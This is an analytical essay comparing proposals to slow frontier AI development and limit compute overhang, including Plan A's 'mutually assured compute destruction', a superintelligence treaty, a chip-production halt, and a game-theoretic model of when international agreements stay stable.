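Kokotajlo wants a failed agreement to leave the world roughly where it was before the deal. Plan A would do this by letting each country destroy the data centers that the other has built since. He and his colleagues call the arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction". It would work in four steps:

1. **Each country keeps a reserve.** Some chips, equal to what the country had before the deal, go into "cold storage", where the other side can't destroy them.

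2. **New chips depend on the rival.** A chip in an American data center works only while it receives codes from China, and a Chinese chip needs codes from the United States. If the codes stop, so does the chip.

3. **New data centers go abroad.** The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that each could seize the other's sites. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would wreck their own GPUs before letting an enemy take them.

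4. **If the deal collapses, one side acts and the other retaliates.** Both lose their newer compute and fall back on their reserves.

Putting the data centers abroad is meant to reduce the danger of war. Kokotajlo says that if China had to fire missiles at data centers in Northern Virginia, the conflict could easily become a world war. He would use both codes and foreign sites because somebody might hack the codes, while foreign sites are crude but hard to fake. If Canada or Mongolia refused to host the data centers, he thinks other countries would agree in return for money and some influence over AI.

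The idea resembles one from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who argued that states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Plan A would make such sabotage easier by building the data centers to be vulnerable.

Destroying the chips removes the overhang objection's second premise, that owners keep the chips and the chips stay useful. It does not address software. Plan A requires companies to publish their research, and an international body then decides which methods are too dangerous to use. Davidson notes that a country breaking the deal could start using all the forbidden methods almost at once.

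### Would a country go through with it?

Davidson doubts that the mechanism would work in time. If a takeoff lasts only days, inspectors would have to notice a violation and governments would have to act on it within hours. The violator could send troops to defend its data centers, and could copy its best model to a safe place before losing them. A third power would make enforcement harder. If only China could reach some of Europe's data centers, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them.

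He worries most about whether governments would choose to act. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects an attack in return, and so holds back. Plan A needs a country to attack even though it expects to lose its own data centers as a result.

China would have an additional reason to hesitate before enforcing the agreement. In the scenario, it has 20% of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States has 35%, but the reserves match the split before the deal, when the United States had 80% and China 8%. If the United States broke the agreement and China enforced it, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much.

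Davidson thinks the two countries would have to destroy factories and robots as well as data centers, because these could soon replace the lost chips. By then, factories and robots might make up most of the physical economy.

Kokotajlo replies that governments should have a lot to lose by destroying compute, because he doesn't want them to do it over a tariff. He expects them to do it only to prevent something worse, such as a rival gaining permanent control over them. If nobody is frightened enough to act, he argues, the danger is probably moderate, and the years of slower progress will still have helped.

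That reply depends on governments judging the danger correctly, and Kokotajlo himself says his greatest concern is that regulators will approve something dangerous. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. This would prevent hesitation, but a false alarm could wreck the economies of both countries.

Less serious disputes would be more common. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a July 2026 critique, criticizes Plan A for setting out how each side can watch and threaten the other without providing real procedures for making decisions together. Kokotajlo expects ordinary diplomacy to handle these disputes. For instance, if a Chinese company developed a method that worried only the Americans, the Americans might threaten tariffs.

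### Leaving the data centers unbuilt

Davidson would rather start with the opposite policy, banning the construction of data centers and chip factories while software slowly improves. A collapse would then be less dangerous, because anyone who wanted more compute would have to build it first. This policy removes the objection's first premise, that chip output continues. He also argues that it keeps more options open, because governments could allow construction later but would find it very hard to destroy valuable existing data centers.

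Kokotajlo says he would be "very happy" with a version of Plan A that bans new data centers and allows more algorithmic progress. He still prefers the original, partly because a government can destroy chips but can't undo the discovery of an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely to defeat safety methods than larger versions of familiar ones. His other reason is that plentiful compute would let companies choose safer designs even if these needed ten times as many chips.

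A commenter on the AI Futures Project's LessWrong announcement proposed a similar variant, "Plan A*", and estimated that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute might gain 15 to 30 years. One person replied that the variant was competitive with Plan A. The estimate seems optimistic. If the compute needed for a given result kept halving every eight months, it would fall by a factor of almost six million in 15 years, so the restrictions would also have to slow algorithmic research a great deal to gain that much time.

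A ban on data centers alone would also be weaker than Davidson's proposal, because chips could still pile up.

### Why a short domestic slowdown needs less protection

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed rules that the United States could adopt without China. It followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support international efforts to control the pace of automated AI development.

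The simplest rule would make companies use all their compute to serve customers. Under a later version, they would use at least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for work on stronger models. The government might instead allow companies to use only models at least nine months old in their AI research. Under the group's preferred system, outside experts would estimate the risk each company creates, and the law would limit that risk to perhaps 1% a month.

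None of these rules would stop companies from adding data centers. The group acknowledges that an international agreement could leave a lot of compute that isn't being used to advance capability, which could cause "a very fast takeoff" once the agreement dissolved. This is why it proposed destroying compute in Plan A. It considers this safeguard less important for a domestic slowdown.

A domestic slowdown and an international agreement differ mainly in how long they would last. The group thinks a domestic slowdown could gain about a year at most before China caught up, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. After one year at the growth rate in Plan A, a takeoff would take four or five months instead of twelve. That loss of time is real but much smaller than the loss after a decade, so building data centers in Mongolia to avoid it would make little sense.

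### A limit on training that leaves the chips in place

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a stricter treaty that could last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like current methods.

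The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1. Smaller runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. Governments would track new chips and search for existing ones. Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site.

The treaty would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. At that rate, without limits on research, a company that kept to the compute cap for five years could then train a model that would take 243 times the cap to train today.

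The research ban weakens the objection's fourth premise, that capability responds quickly to added compute, because developers would have few new methods to try on larger machines. The treaty also addresses the third premise, that the restriction ends suddenly, by suggesting conditions for lifting the limits, such as a record of solving alignment problems over several years. But it can't guarantee an orderly end, and the chips would still exist if a government withdrew.

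Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Existing chips might let such a government build superintelligence before others could stop it. If the treaty also shut down the chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They decided against a shutdown because they wanted people to keep using current AI. They rely on inspections and enforcement instead.

This version of the treaty still has major drawbacks. Governments would have to monitor researchers as well as machines, and the United States would give up its lead in AI. People would also lose whatever benefits stronger AI might have brought.

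### A halt to chip production

*We need a hardware moratorium now* (Knaan Harpaz, 2026) proposes stopping the production and sale of new AI chips for training clusters. Governments would enforce this through the chip factories and exports of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes these machines. Knaan Harpaz argues that a data center is fairly easy to hide but a modern chip factory is not.

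A production halt removes the first premise. In the earlier example of a 2027 US freeze, 40 million H100-equivalents were running at the start and 10 million were awaiting installation. If factories had stopped as well, running compute could have grown at most 1.25-fold when the freeze ended, instead of threefold. If only production had stopped, builders would soon have installed the 10 million, leaving no idle stock.

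Software could still improve during the halt. To address this, Knaan Harpaz proposes letting production resume in small steps, so that the accumulated methods aren't suddenly applied to a large supply of new chips. Governments would have to keep to that schedule under pressure from industry and rivals. Belrose doubted they would do so after a training pause.

Knaan Harpaz expects the halt to cost trillions of dollars, probably cause a recession, and harm weather modeling, medical imaging and other work that uses the same chips. The halt would also leave existing clusters running, and these may already be large enough to train dangerous models.

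### How growing compute wears down an agreement

Even if both countries obey an agreement, growing compute can make it harder to maintain. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) analyzes an example in which a follower country is six months behind the leader. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because at first it gets 81% of its progress by copying the leader, and it has less to copy as it gets closer.

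If both countries pause but the follower secretly resumes on the first day, it needs 12 months to match the leader's best model from before the pause. Compute doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret program that starts after a year needs 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. In the two-year case, the gap between the countries' models is the same as when the pause began, but the leader has less than half as long to discover the program and respond.

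Gan then asks when both countries would still prefer to cooperate. In the example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from cheating successfully. Let *w* be the number of months available to catch a cheat, and *m* the average number of discoveries per month that monitoring would produce. The chance of catching the cheat in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*), and a country that is caught ends up in the open race. Cheating doesn't pay if

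m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and cooperating instead of racing raises it by 1.5. Neither country will accept a net loss, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. Both conditions hold only if *w* is at least 6.9 months. After month 18.9, the follower can catch up in less time than that, and the agreement is no longer worthwhile.

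If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds through month 31.8. The example ends there because a country that began cheating then could not catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement. At the original monitoring cost, cooperation lasts through month 25.5 if the countries also commit to the same level of safety research and verify it.

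Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. With the much higher risks from the earlier model of pauses, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to 10.4. Before month 6.1, a renewed race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than resume development. Davidson's objection to compute destruction is similar, because a threat deters nobody if carrying it out would hurt the country that made it.

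The results are a particular problem for Plan A, because its pause lasts five years and it deliberately lets other countries catch up. In Gan's example, a follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. At the original monitoring cost, the two countries could not reach an agreement. Gan's model does not include compute destruction, though, and a credible threat of it would make cheating less attractive.

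### Would limiting construction slow the clock?

Gan takes the growth of compute as given and does not study a limit on construction. But the paper reports that cooperation would last only through month 10.9 if compute doubled every three months instead of six, which suggests that slower growth would help cooperation last longer.

The table applies Gan's equation for the follower to slower growth. In the last two columns, only the 13.3 months is Gan's figure, and the rest are inferences.

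| Start of the secret program | Catch-up time if compute doubles every 6 months | If it doubles every 12 months | If it stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12.0 months | 13.3 months | 15 months |
| After 12 months | 8.6 months | 11.3 months | 15 months |
| After 24 months | 5.7 months | 9.4 months | 15 months |

If compute stopped growing in both countries, the catch-up time would stop shrinking. At half the usual growth rate, it would still be about 7.7 months at the end of a 36-month pause, above the minimum of 6.9 months.

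But countries would give up the income and services that new data centers provide, which makes cooperation less attractive. By the same rough method, if this loss exceeded about 23% of the gain from cooperating, the agreement would fail from the start even if compute didn't grow.

The calculation also assumes that a country can't secretly add compute. If chip factories kept running during a construction limit, a government could store the chips and install them at a hidden site when it decided to cheat. The treaty would have to limit chip production as well, or give inspectors access to warehouses.
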